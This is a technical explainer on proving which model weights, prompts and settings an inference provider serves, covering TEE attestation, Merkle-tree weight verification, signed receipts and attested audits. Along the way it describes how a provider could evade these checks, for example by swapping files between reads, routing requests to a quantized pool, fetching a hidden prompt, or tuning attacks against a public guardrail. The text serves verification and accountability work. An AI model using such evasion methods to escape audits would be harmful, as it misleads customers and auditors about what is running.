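The solution is to bind the report to the key that encrypts the connection. BlindLlama's *Attested TLS* describes how to do this for TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. The TEE generates the TLS certificate and includes the certificate's hash in the signed report. The client compares this hash with the hash of the certificate used in its own connection, and disconnects if they differ. A dishonest server can copy the report and the certificate, but it can't complete the connection without the private key, which never leaves the TEE.

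Tinfoil binds its reports to a TLS key in the same way. Client software in a browser cannot tie a connection to a particular key, so for browsers Tinfoil encrypts each request body with another key named in the report. An attested key also reduces the need for a nonce, because when a server completes the TLS handshake, the client knows that the holder of the private key is at the other end at that moment, even if the report is hours old. This may be why Tinfoil can send attestation reports through a caching server that clients do not need to trust.

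### A loader that fits any model

None of this evidence depends on the weights yet. The virtual machine boots with an inference program, and the hardware measures it before the program reads the 140 GB of weights from disk.

The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic separates the program from the weights. The program in the TEE is a loader that must be "agnostic to the model architecture and weights". It cannot contain the model owner's secrets because anyone with a copy of the program could extract them. Because the loader is generic, one carefully audited program can also serve many models and rarely needs to change.

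The weights arrive encrypted, and a key management service holds the decryption key. The loader sends the service an attestation report containing a temporary public key. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back, so only the attested loader can use it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference architecture that also releases model keys only after attestation.

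This protects the model owner well against theft but gives a customer little evidence of which model is running. Suppose the provider has two encrypted models, the advertised one with 70 billion weights and another with 8 billion. The key service will release either key to the attested loader, and the customer receives the same valid report in both cases. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the decryption key, which could show which model the loader received. But the log belongs to whoever runs the key service, and that may be the provider the customer is trying to check.

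The report can identify the weights only if their hash is part of what the hardware signs. The measured loader can hash the weights it reads and add the result to the report, as *Attestable Audit* outlines. BlindLlama's report also includes a hash of the weights. Alternatively, the provider can put the expected hash into the measured configuration before boot, along with software that rejects any other weights.

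The check must also apply to the bytes that the program uses, because the provider controls the disk. If the loader hashes the files and then reads them again to fill the GPU's memory, the provider can swap the files between the two reads. *How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) raises this objection to checking a signature on the files after downloading them. A loader can avoid the problem by copying the files once into protected memory, hashing them there and using that same copy. But it can't confirm that the files are correct until all 140 GB have arrived, and somebody has to write or modify the inference software to work this way.

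### A hash tree over the weights

A Merkle tree lets software check each small piece of a large file as it arrives. The tree's builder divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of hashes until only one, the root hash, remains.

Take a toy file with four blocks that contain the characters 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their SHA-256 hashes, h₁ to h₄, begin 6b86b273, d4735e3a, 4e074085 and 4b227777. The tree above them is

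p = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

q = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(p ‖ q)

where H is the hash function. Someone who already has the root can check the fourth block with only two more hashes, h₃ and p. They hash the block, join the result to h₃ and hash again to get q, then join p to q, hash once more and compare the outcome with the root. If the provider has changed the block from 4 to 5, its hash begins ef2d127d instead, and the result no longer matches the root. Supplying a false h₃ or p would not help the provider, because it would need to find different inputs that lead to the same root.

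Tinfoil described its tool for this, Modelwrap, in February 2026. It uses blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes) and hashes of 32 bytes. Instead of joining hashes in pairs, it packs 128 of them into each 4 KB block of hashes. The 140 GB of weights fill 140,000,000,000 / 4,096 blocks, or about 34.2 million, and each of these data blocks has its own hash at the lowest level of the tree:

| Level of the tree | Hashes | 4 KB blocks to store them | Size |
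|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the data blocks | 34,179,688 | 267,029 | 1.09 GB |
| Second level | 267,029 | 2,087 | 8.5 MB |
| Third level | 2,087 | 17 | 70 KB |
| Fourth level | 17 | 1 | 4 KB |
| Root | 1 | none | 32 bytes |

The tree takes up about 1.1 GB, or 0.8% of the size of the weights, which agrees with the overhead Tinfoil measured. A tree built from pairs would need about twice as much space and have 26 levels above the lowest hashes. The root is 32 bytes for a model of any size.

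The Linux kernel does the checking with a component called dm-verity, which Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. When the inference server requests part of a weight file, the kernel fetches the block from disk and checks it against the tree. Checking one block takes five hash computations, one for the block and one at each of the tree's four levels. The kernel can record which blocks of hashes it has already checked, so reading the whole file takes little more than one hash computation per block.

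If a block fails the check, the server gets a read error instead of the data. The inference software needs no modification, and Tinfoil runs the standard version of vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server. The checks make the model slower to load, but they don't slow its answers once the weights are in the GPU's memory.

The root still has to be connected to the hardware's report. In Tinfoil's current design, a configuration file contains the root, and the kernel's command line contains the SHA-256 hash of that file. During boot, the virtual machine checks the file against this hash. The CPU's measurement covers the command line, so loading other weights requires a new root, which changes the file, the command line and the measurement that the CPU signs. Attestation still covers only the state at boot, but that state determines which data the kernel will later accept from the weight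 volume (the section of the disk that holds the weights).

The provider controls the disk, so it might still get around the check by changing the disk's header. In dm-verity, this header normally specifies the hash function, the block size and the number of blocks, and the root hash does not cover the header. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) therefore has the virtual machine ignore the header and take the settings from fixed constants and the attested configuration.

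A bigger concern is that dm-verity checks only the volume it is configured to check. The provider could mount the correct weights and start the inference server with a path to different ones, or with a program that downloads another model over the network. The kernel would then be protecting files that the server doesn't use. In Tinfoil's instructions, the path given to the inference server contains the root hash, so the configuration file makes it easy to see the connection between the server and the verified volume. A verifier has to read that file and know what the program does before concluding anything from the root hash.

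The root also differs from the SHA-256 hash of a weight file. It covers a disk image with all of the model's files, including its settings, and Modelwrap mixes a value derived from the model's name and version into every hash. Identical weights published under two names therefore have different roots. Anyone can find out which model a root belongs to by running Modelwrap on a specific version of an open model from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, and comparing the results.

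The method also works for closed weights. Modelwrap can encrypt the disk image after building the tree, so the root identifies the decrypted contents. The decryption key can be restricted to an attested virtual machine. Customers can then check the root only against earlier roots or an auditor's record.

### Signatures, reproducible builds and logs

A verifier also needs to know whose model the root represents and what source code the software measurements represent.

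A model's developer can publish a signed manifest that lists each of the model's files with its hash. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for this called Model Signing. Developers can sign the manifest with Sigstore, a free service, so that they don't have to guard a signing key for years. Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts only minutes and ties the signature to an identity, such as an email account or an automated build process.

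This signature shows that the developer vouches for the files, but not that a server is running them. It becomes useful to a customer when combined with attestation, which connects a root to the server. Someone still has to rebuild the disk image from the signed files to show that they match that root.

People read the software's source code, but the hardware measures the finished program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that when one party controls how the source is turned into a program, the others cannot be sure that it added nothing. They recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces exactly the same bytes. Each party can then build the program itself and compare the result with the published one.

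Every stage has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging the final image, because a different timestamp in a single file would change the measurement. Tinfoil fixes the version of every component in its virtual machine image so that others can rebuild it byte for byte. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either using analysis tools to compare the program with its source or using a program that a third party has built and checked. The verifier has to take more on trust with either option.

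Reproducible builds let a verifier check one release, but a provider could still prepare a special release for a single customer. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. The log is a Merkle tree to which its operator can only add entries. To prove that a measurement is in a log of a billion entries, the operator supplies about 30 hashes, less than 1 KB. Client software can reject any measurement that comes without this proof.

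Tinfoil's build process signs the expected measurements of each release through Sigstore and records them in Sigstore's public log. A provider can still publish a bad release, but doing so leaves a permanent record that others can find. The protection depends on someone checking the log and on everyone seeing the same version of it.

A customer who cares about a specific set of weights must also check which release the evidence refers to. Tinfoil's clients connect to a router that runs in its own TEE and verifies the machines that run the models. The router's measured code fixes which software repository belongs to each model, but the router accepts the latest release from that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with new weights, and a client that checks only the router's measurement would not notice. The router provides a list of the releases it has accepted, which a customer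 can use to look up the configuration file and the root.

### The exact statement

If every check succeeds, the verifier can state:

*After the verifier sent its nonce, genuine chips in confidential mode signed evidence that the TEE holding this connection's private key had booted software with measurement M, configured to load the model only from a volume with root hash R.*

This statement relies on the chip makers' keys and on someone having examined the code behind M. It covers what is running but not where. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about attestation of virtual machines in general. The statement also does not by itself show that the weights with fingerprint H produced a particular answer. To show that, the verifier has to match R to the files that H identifies, and confirm from the code that the software passes the weights to the GPU unchanged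 and uses them to answer every request on that connection.

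## What can change the answers while the weight hash stays the same

In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that its answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes caused the problem. None of them involved the weights, so a customer checking a weight hash would have seen the same value throughout. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, so the model lost track of why it had made earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. In a later test, the line lowered the score by 3%.

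### What each kind of evidence covers

The measured configuration can include the command that starts the server and the settings in that command. Other settings, such as the temperature, arrive with each request, so a report about the server's state at boot can't include them.

A per-response receipt can cover these later settings. It is a signed statement that ties one request and its answer to an attested environment. A thorough receipt would look like this:

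receipt = Sign(nonce, A, R, H(system prompt), H(messages), H(settings), H(answer))

Here A is the hash of the server's attestation report, R is the root hash of the weights, and the signing key exists only inside the TEE. Customers know their own messages, so separate hashes let them tell which part changed.

With a receipt of this kind, the evidence would reveal a change in each layer as follows:

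| Layer | Weight hash | Measured configuration | Per-response receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | Only if the server loads it at startup | Yes |
| Chat template | Only if the hash covers the template file | Yes, if the server loads it at startup | Only through the report it refers to |
| Adapter | No | Only if the server loads it at startup | Only if the receipt names the adapter |
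| Quantization at load time | No | Yes | Only through the report it refers to |
| Precision of the attention cache | No | Yes | Only through the report it refers to |
| Sampling settings | No | Defaults and limits only | Yes |
| Reasoning budget | No | Defaults and limits only | Yes |
| Draft model | No | Yes | Only through the report it refers to |
| Output filter | No | Yes, if it runs inside the TEE | Yes, if the receipt covers the text before and after |
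| Tools | No | Which tools the server may call | Their results, if the receipt covers them |
| Cached answers | No | Yes, if the cache is inside the TEE | Yes, if the cache is outside the TEE |

### The text that reaches the model

A server can read its system prompt from a file at startup or fetch it from a database for each request. Only the file can be part of the boot measurement. If the server fetches the prompt, a verifier who reads the measured code learns that the server adds some text, but not what the text is or when it changes.

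The chat template turns a list of messages into the single string that the model reads, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. It can also insert text, such as the date or a default system prompt. Open models usually come with a template in a file next to the weights, so a hash of only the weight files doesn't cover it. Tinfoil's root hash covers the whole disk image, including the template, but a startup option can make the server use a different one.

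The reasoning budget limits how much hidden reasoning the model does before it answers. Claude Code sends this setting to Anthropic's servers with each request, so the server's configuration can stay the same when the application's default changes. A receipt from the server would have recorded "medium" from March 4 onward. The receipt would also have exposed the bug in the reasoning history if the hash of the messages covered earlier reasoning and the customer had a full copy to compare.

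When the model uses tools, measured code can restrict which services the server calls, and a receipt can record what those services returned. Neither shows that a search engine's results were accurate or complete.

### Weights that differ from the files

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies a model without changing its files. In the common LoRA method, the software replaces a weight matrix W with

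W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With B and A only 16 columns and 16 rows wide, respectively, the adapter adds about 262,000, or 0.4%. That is enough to change a model's tone or remove some of its refusals. A server that loads adapters on request can therefore serve many different models from one verified volume, and the verifier needs a hash of the adapter as well.

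Quantization at load time also leaves the files unchanged. Suppose the server rounds each weight to a multiple of 0.1 and stores that multiple as a 4-bit integer. The weights 0.12, −0.37 and 0.70 become 1, −4 and 7, which stand for 0.1, −0.4 and 0.7. If the server does this while reading the 16-bit files, every block from the disk passes the hash check, but the GPU holds different numbers. The option that turns on the rounding is usually in the startup command, where a verifier can find it. But if the software sets the precision automatically, for example based on free memory, the verifier has to find that rule in the code.

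The attention cache holds intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, these take up about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 33 GB. Storing them at 8 bits halves the memory needed and slightly changes the probabilities of later tokens. The cache's precision is also normally a startup option.

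### From probabilities to the final answer

At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have 0.75 and 0.25 at T = 2. The server's configuration can set a default temperature or a permitted range, but only a receipt can show the value used for a particular answer.

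Mistakes in the sampling code are harder to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case on Google's TPU chips. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. Parts of the program then identified different tokens as the most likely, and the sampling code sometimes excluded the most likely token. In August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix this and removed an older workaround. These changes exposed a second bug, in an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

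Attestation would have shown customers that the software had changed in August, but not that the new version was faulty. Reading the source code would probably not have helped much, because the fault appeared only after compilation.

Some servers use a draft model, a small model that proposes the next few tokens so that the large model can check them all at once. With the standard acceptance rule, this saves time without changing the distribution of answers. Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 0.5, the draft model gives it 0.8, and the only other token is B. The server accepts a proposed A with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, and otherwise outputs B. It always accepts a proposed B. Token A therefore appears in 0.8 × 0.625 = 50% of cases, which matches the large model's probability.

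A provider that accepted every proposal would output A 80% of the time, and the text would come from the small draft model, even though the large model's weights would still be in memory with the correct hash. The acceptance rule in the measured code therefore matters more to the verifier than the identity of the draft model.

Output filters can shorten the finished text or replace it with a refusal. *AEX* defines a record of such changes, in which each intermediary signs the hash of the complete output it received together with the hash of the one it passed on. Customers then know that an intermediary changed the answer, though they may never see the original.

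An endpoint can return a cached answer without running the model. A cache outside the TEE can't produce a receipt containing the customer's new nonce, but if the cache is inside, the key that signs new answers could also sign a stored one, so the verifier has to check the code for a cache.

### Showing where a quantized copy came from

Many providers quantize a model in advance and store the result as a new file with its own hash. A verifier who knows only the hash of the 140 GB model cannot tell whether a 4-bit file contains a rounded copy of it or a different model. If the model is open, the verifier could repeat the quantization and compare the results, as long as the procedure produces exactly the same bytes every time. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model because they don't have the original weights.

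*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest the conversion. The conversion runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode. The requester names an operation and sends a challenge. The virtual machine copies the inputs from the untrusted disk into protected memory, hashes them there, performs the operation and hashes the outputs. It puts both sets of hashes into the custom data of its TDX report, which Intel's signing software signs.

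For quantization, the signed evidence covers

h(M), h(tokenizer), h(settings), h(method), h(M′)

and the GPU's own report, where M is the original model and M′ the quantized one. The tokenizer is the component that splits text into tokens. If h(M) matches the developer's published hash and h(M′) matches the hash in a server's attestation report, the verifier knows that the server's file came from the original by the named method. The evidence does not show how much the rounding changed the model's behavior.

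In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, quantization took 774 seconds without these measurements and 813 with them. The extra 39 seconds hardly matter, because a provider needs to do this only once for each quantized file. Attestable Audit, the design for checking closed-weight models, also includes a verified quantization step.

PAL\*M can also attest fine-tuning. Training software often leaves a large dataset on disk, where the provider could alter a record between an initial check and its use, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the software reads it. The software often reads records in random order, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together modulo a large prime, which gives the same final value in any order. For example, toy hashes of 3, 5 and 7 always multiply to 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when the prime is 11. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the host can't secretly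 swap two records. For Llama-3.1-8B, this lengthened a fine-tuning run from 258 minutes to 262.

A third use is to attest answers. For a single prompt, the evidence contains hashes of the prompt, the weights, the tokenizer and the response. For a chat session, it also contains a hash of the conversation so far, which would reveal whether the provider had left out an earlier turn.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Time spent hashing |
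|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 27.2 s |
| Session of 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 28.3 s |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report that PAL\*M's overhead was 66% of the total time for a single prompt, so the prompt took almost three times as long as it did without PAL\*M. The extra time barely grew in a session with 50 prompts because nearly all of it went into hashing, mostly of the 15 GB of weights.

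A server can avoid this overhead by hashing the weights once at startup. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) reports that this took about a minute for each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Its system also avoids needing a hardware signature for every answer. The TEE creates a signing key in its own memory, the hardware attests that key once, and the TEE then uses it to sign each answer. In the paper's question-answering tests, this added at most 0.005% to the computing time, compared with 0.07% to 0.13% for hardware signatures. These percentages are small partly because each query also went through a slow monitoring model.

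PAL\*M's inference evidence has no separate field for sampling settings, so a verifier has to get them from the measured code or the prompt's data. The prototype also assumes that the weights fit in one GPU's memory, but the 140 GB model does not fit. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a formal model of a protocol. They assumed that the hardware is secure and excluded physical attacks.

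### Requests that go to another server

An attestation report provides no evidence about requests that never reach the attested server. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes a case where requests were sent to the wrong servers by accident. On August 5, Anthropic's router began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

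Over the whole period, about 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4. It attributed the problem to a bug and said it never reduces quality because of demand. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic does not say whether the long-context servers held different weights. If the weights were the same, all the servers would have passed a weight check, and only a comparison of their configurations could have shown the difference.

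Spot checks might also have missed the error. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who attested 100 independently routed connections would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. But the routing was "sticky": follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so one customer's 100 checks might have been little better than one.

One solution is to put the router in a TEE as well. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a router for businesses that resell access to several AI providers. Only the 851 lines of code that carry requests and answers run inside the TEE. The reseller's ordinary server still handles logins and billing and chooses which of the reseller's provider accounts to use. The protected code forwards each request unchanged, and only to addresses included in its measurement, so a reseller can't send a customer's request to a cheap model on its own machine.

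AEGIS assumes the providers at those addresses are honest. It could show that an answer came from a developer's official endpoint, which would solve much of the problem with shadow APIs, but it couldn't show which weights the developer used. To show that, the router would have to verify each model server's attestation before forwarding anything to it, as Tinfoil's router does.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attested gateway that gives the client a signed record of each request. In a trial of 30 live requests sent over a single route to a model recorded as gpt-5.5, the client accepted every record. The model identifier was presumably the provider's own label, so the records are evidence of the path a request took but not of the weights used to answer it.

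Instead of trusting a router, a client can require a receipt with every answer. If the model server signs the receipt, it doesn't matter how the request got there. The client must treat a missing receipt as a failure, because otherwise a provider could attach receipts only to answers from its good servers. In AEX, the client can mark the receipt as required, and a provider that can't supply one should return an error instead of an answer.

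A receipt for a streamed answer has to cover text that arrives in pieces. AEX gives each piece a hash Hᵢ that includes its position, and links the hashes in a chain:

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

The chain starts from a hash of the request, and the provider signs the chain's final value. If an intermediary deletes, inserts or reorders a piece, the client calculates a final value that doesn't match the signed one. If the stream stops early, the final signature is missing.

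AEX explicitly does not claim to prove which weights produced the answer or whether there was a hidden prompt, because any trusted party can sign. Its receipts would be much stronger if the signing key existed only inside a TEE whose attestation report included the root hash of the weights.

### Putting a guardrail into the evidence

Companies that build an AI agent on someone else's model often promise that a guardrail checks the agent's answers, but users can't see whether it runs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) puts the guardrail inside a TEE with a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. Both are open source, and the hardware measures them. The agent, including its system prompt, loads afterward and stays private. For each answer, the TEE signs a hash of the user's input and the response.

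In simulations, a developer changed a line of the guardrail's code, altered the attestation document or changed the response afterward. Verification detected every attempt. The guardrail and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower in the TEE, and each attestation took another 0.1 seconds.

The proof does not cover the weights of GPT-5.1, because the agent used that model through an outside service. One of the two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, also ran on an outside service. It is a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. For this guardrail, the proof shows that the measured code called a service under the name Llama Guard and applied its verdict, but the measurement would have been the same if another classifier had been substituted.

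Even the correct guardrail makes mistakes. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Llama Guard recognized only 54% of the unsafe examples. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also practice against it until harmful answers get through. A badly designed wrapper might let the agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the check. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise a proof of guardrail execution as a proof of safety.

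Duddu and He go further by also identifying the models that check an answer. Their system answers questions about confidential documents. One model writes an answer, a second looks for leaked secrets, and a third rewrites the answer if necessary. All three run inside the TEE, and each step has its own signed record that identifies the model.

### Committing to a prompt without showing it

Providers have several reasons to keep prompts secret. Jin and colleagues treat system prompts as a developer's proprietary knowledge, which competitors could copy. Users could also exploit a published prompt. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) gives the example of a public agency using a language model to help score research proposals. If applicants knew the scoring rules and the model's tendencies, they would write to suit the model instead of focusing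 on scientific merit. But a rejected applicant has a legitimate interest in knowing that the agency applied the same rules to everyone.

A hash can reconcile these interests to some extent. The provider picks a long random number s, called a salt, and publishes the commitment

c = SHA-256(s ‖ p)

where p is the prompt. The measured server computes the same value from the prompt it uses and includes it in every receipt. Customers learn nothing about the prompt's wording, but they can see when it changes, and they can compare receipts to find out whether others get the same one. If there is a dispute, the provider gives s and p to an auditor, who recomputes c. The provider can't show the auditor a more innocent prompt, because the result would not match c.

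The salt prevents outsiders from guessing the prompt and checking their guesses against the hash. Suppose the prompt is one line that sets a word limit for text between tool calls and another for final answers, and an outsider knows all of it except the two numbers. Without a salt, they could hash all one million combinations of limits up to 1,000 in about a second and see which one matches.

Duddu and He include the system prompt in the signed record of each answer, along with the inputs, the model's measurement and the output. They assume the prompt's owner publishes a commitment for verifiers to compare with the record. Bicakci proposes a similar record for grant decisions, covering the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the result. The record contains separate hashes of the applicant's original file and the cleaned-up text the model reads, so an auditor can check whether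 the agency left anything out.

Many system prompts contain the date or the user's name, so a commitment to the whole prompt would change constantly. The provider could instead commit to the fixed text and let the measured code fill in the rest, with the inserted values hashed separately.

I think commitments to the prompt answer most of the arguments for keeping it secret, since a provider can keep the wording private and still let customers see that it has changed. They help less when a customer is worried about what the prompt says. If the prompt always included an instruction to recommend the provider's own products, the commitment would not change because of it, and only someone who read the prompt could object.

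### One model name, two server pools

Suppose a provider sells the 140 GB model under one name but runs two pools of servers, all using TEEs. One pool has the original 16-bit weights with root hash R₁₆, and the other has a 4-bit copy with root hash R₄. A router outside the TEEs sends 20% of requests to the 4-bit pool. Every server also fetches a hidden prompt telling the model to keep its answers short, which is stored in a database. If a customer sends 500 requests, about 100 answers come from the 4-bit copy, and the hidden prompt affects all 500.

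| Evidence | Reveals the 4-bit pool? | Reveals the hidden prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature on the 16-bit files | No | No |
| Attestation of one server that the provider selects | No | Only that the code fetches a prompt |
| Attestation on every connection, accepting only R₁₆ | Yes, the client refuses those servers | Only that the code fetches a prompt |
| Attested router that forwards only to servers with R₁₆ | It rules the pool out | No |
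| Provider's signed receipt for the request and answer alone | No | No |
| TEE-signed receipt with the weights, prompt commitment and messages | Yes, for each answer | Yes, including any change to it, but not its wording |
| Statistical test of the outputs | Probably not at 20% | Probably, if most answers become shorter |

With the full receipts, the customer can check just ten of the 500, chosen at random, and have an 89% chance of finding at least one from the 4-bit pool. The customer can choose the ten after the answers arrive, when the provider can no longer change where it sent the requests.

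A provider may still be keeping its promise when R₄ appears in a receipt. If the contract allows quantized copies, the provider can supply a PAL\*M proof that R₄ identifies a file made from the original weights, and the customer can accept both roots. Without that proof, the customer knows only that about a fifth of the answers came from a different set of weights.

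## Linking the served weights to the weights that were evaluated

Customers of a closed model cannot tell which weights the root hash in a receipt identifies, because they have no files to compare it with. The weights could be the version that passed a safety test, an early version, or a copy retrained to stop refusing requests.

The number acquires a meaning once someone the customers trust has examined the weights with that hash and signed the result. The customers then have two signed statements:

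- *From the evaluator:* the weights with hash h scored R on test T.
- *From the server:* the weights with hash h produced this answer.

Since h is the same in both, the answer came from weights that scored R on T. An evaluation that gives only a product name can't support this conclusion, because the provider decides which files run under that name.

Few outside evaluators can sign the first statement. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide how much access outsiders get, and often let them only send inputs and read outputs. An evaluator with only this access never has the file, and can report h only if the endpoint attests it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists.

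### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a procedure that produces both statements even though the parties distrust one another. The provider won't show its weights to the auditor. The auditor will share its test questions with a regulator but not with the provider, which could train on them. The computers belong to a third party that neither side trusts. Before anything runs, the auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset.

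An optional first stage, PREPARE, makes a quantized copy for hardware that can't hold the original. A TEE boots from a public software image and attests itself. The provider checks the report and uploads the model M, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE decrypts M, quantizes it to get a smaller model M′ and hashes both. It returns M′ to the provider in encrypted form, publishes signed evidence of the pair

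h(M), h(M′)

in a transparency log, and shuts down.

For the audit, a fresh TEE attests itself in the same way, and this time both sides upload something. The provider sends M′, and the auditor sends the audit code and the dataset, each encrypted with its own key. The TEE runs the audit code in a sandbox, which keeps it from tampering with the software that does the hashing and signing. The code produces a single aggregate result R, such as a percentage, so the questions and answers stay inside. The TEE then publishes R with signed evidence that covers

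h(M′), h(audit code and data), R

Implementers have to make sure the signature covers the last item, the result R. The paper's text describes evidence that binds the result, but its pseudocode passes only the two hashes to the signing step. Leaving R out of the signature would let a provider publish genuine evidence next to a better score than the evaluation produced.

In the final stage, a user uses the model. The serving TEE downloads the earlier evidence from the log and includes it in its own attestation. When the provider uploads the weights, the TEE hashes them and shuts down if the hash doesn't match the evidence. The user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt, then receives the answer with signed evidence that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R. Users can keep this evidence and show it to a regulator if the model gives an answer that a good audit should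 have prevented.

The procedure also lets a provider serve the full model M when the auditor has tested only the quantized copy M′. Schnabl and colleagues treat that audit as a valid approximation, but their own measurements suggest that whether a score carries over from M′ to M depends on the test.

### The prototype's scores and costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEEs, which ran the model on an ordinary CPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model without a TEE and the 16-bit model on a GPU:

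| | 4-bit, CPU with TEE | 4-bit, CPU without TEE | 16-bit, GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (XSum) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The 4-bit model scores 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit model on the multiple-choice questions, but their toxicity results differ by only one answer in 500. A customer of the 16-bit model who relied on an audit of the 4-bit copy would therefore get roughly the right toxicity rate but underestimate the model's accuracy. Part of the accuracy gap comes from a difference in input length limits.

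Twelve toxic answers in 500 are compatible with a true toxicity rate from about 1.4% to 4.1%. The hardware's signature guarantees that the agreed code counted twelve, but narrowing that range requires more questions.

By these figures, the audit cost about 48 times as much in the TEE as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, which matches the cost of the CPU without a TEE. At the prototype's speed, a million-token audit would take more than six days and cost $58, compared with about 83 minutes and $1.20 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a GPU with confidential computing support could reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

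They also considered running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake, but breaking any one TEE is then enough to leak the weights or the questions. The design also does not stop users from trying to copy the model by prompting it many times.

### Property cards

The idea of joining signed statements by a shared hash appeared earlier in *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024). Developers often publish a model card, a short document that lists a model's training, intended uses and test scores, and readers have to take the contents on trust. Laminator computes the entries inside a TEE and signs them. Duddu and colleagues call the resulting documents "property cards". A card can describe a dataset, a model or a single answer.

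One of their test models predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and its accuracy was 81.09%. Two of Laminator's attestations for it would look like this:

Sign("accuracy", h(M), h(D), 81.09%)

Sign("answer", h(M), h(input), h(output))

Here D is the test dataset. Both lines contain h(M), so a bank customer who receives the second can use the first to find out how accurate the model was. Other attestations cover the model's fairness, its resistance to manipulated inputs, the makeup of its training data and the training itself. Each kind comes from a separate measured program, and the verifier keeps a list of which program may attest which property.

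In Laminator, the provider supplies the test dataset and could choose an easy one, so an outside organization has to certify that it is suitable. Attestable Audits has the auditor supply the dataset instead and hides it from the provider. Duddu and colleagues ran Laminator on Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, with models of 12,290 to 14.7 million weights. The largest was a 59 MB file, less than 1/2,000 the size of the 140 GB model.

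### Evaluating a developer's secret weights

In 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI ran a trial evaluation in a TEE with nothing at stake, testing GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the first such test of a commercial developer's secret weights, those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Google sent the weights into a TEE with one H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, sent prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm that no model had processed before, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own private set. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or responses.

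Each side had to approve the other's code before it ran. Under the plan, Google could redact secret parts of its code, and software would confirm that the redacted parts called only functions that can't send data out. Gemini depended on too much proprietary code for this to work fully, and AVERI went ahead knowing that nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code.

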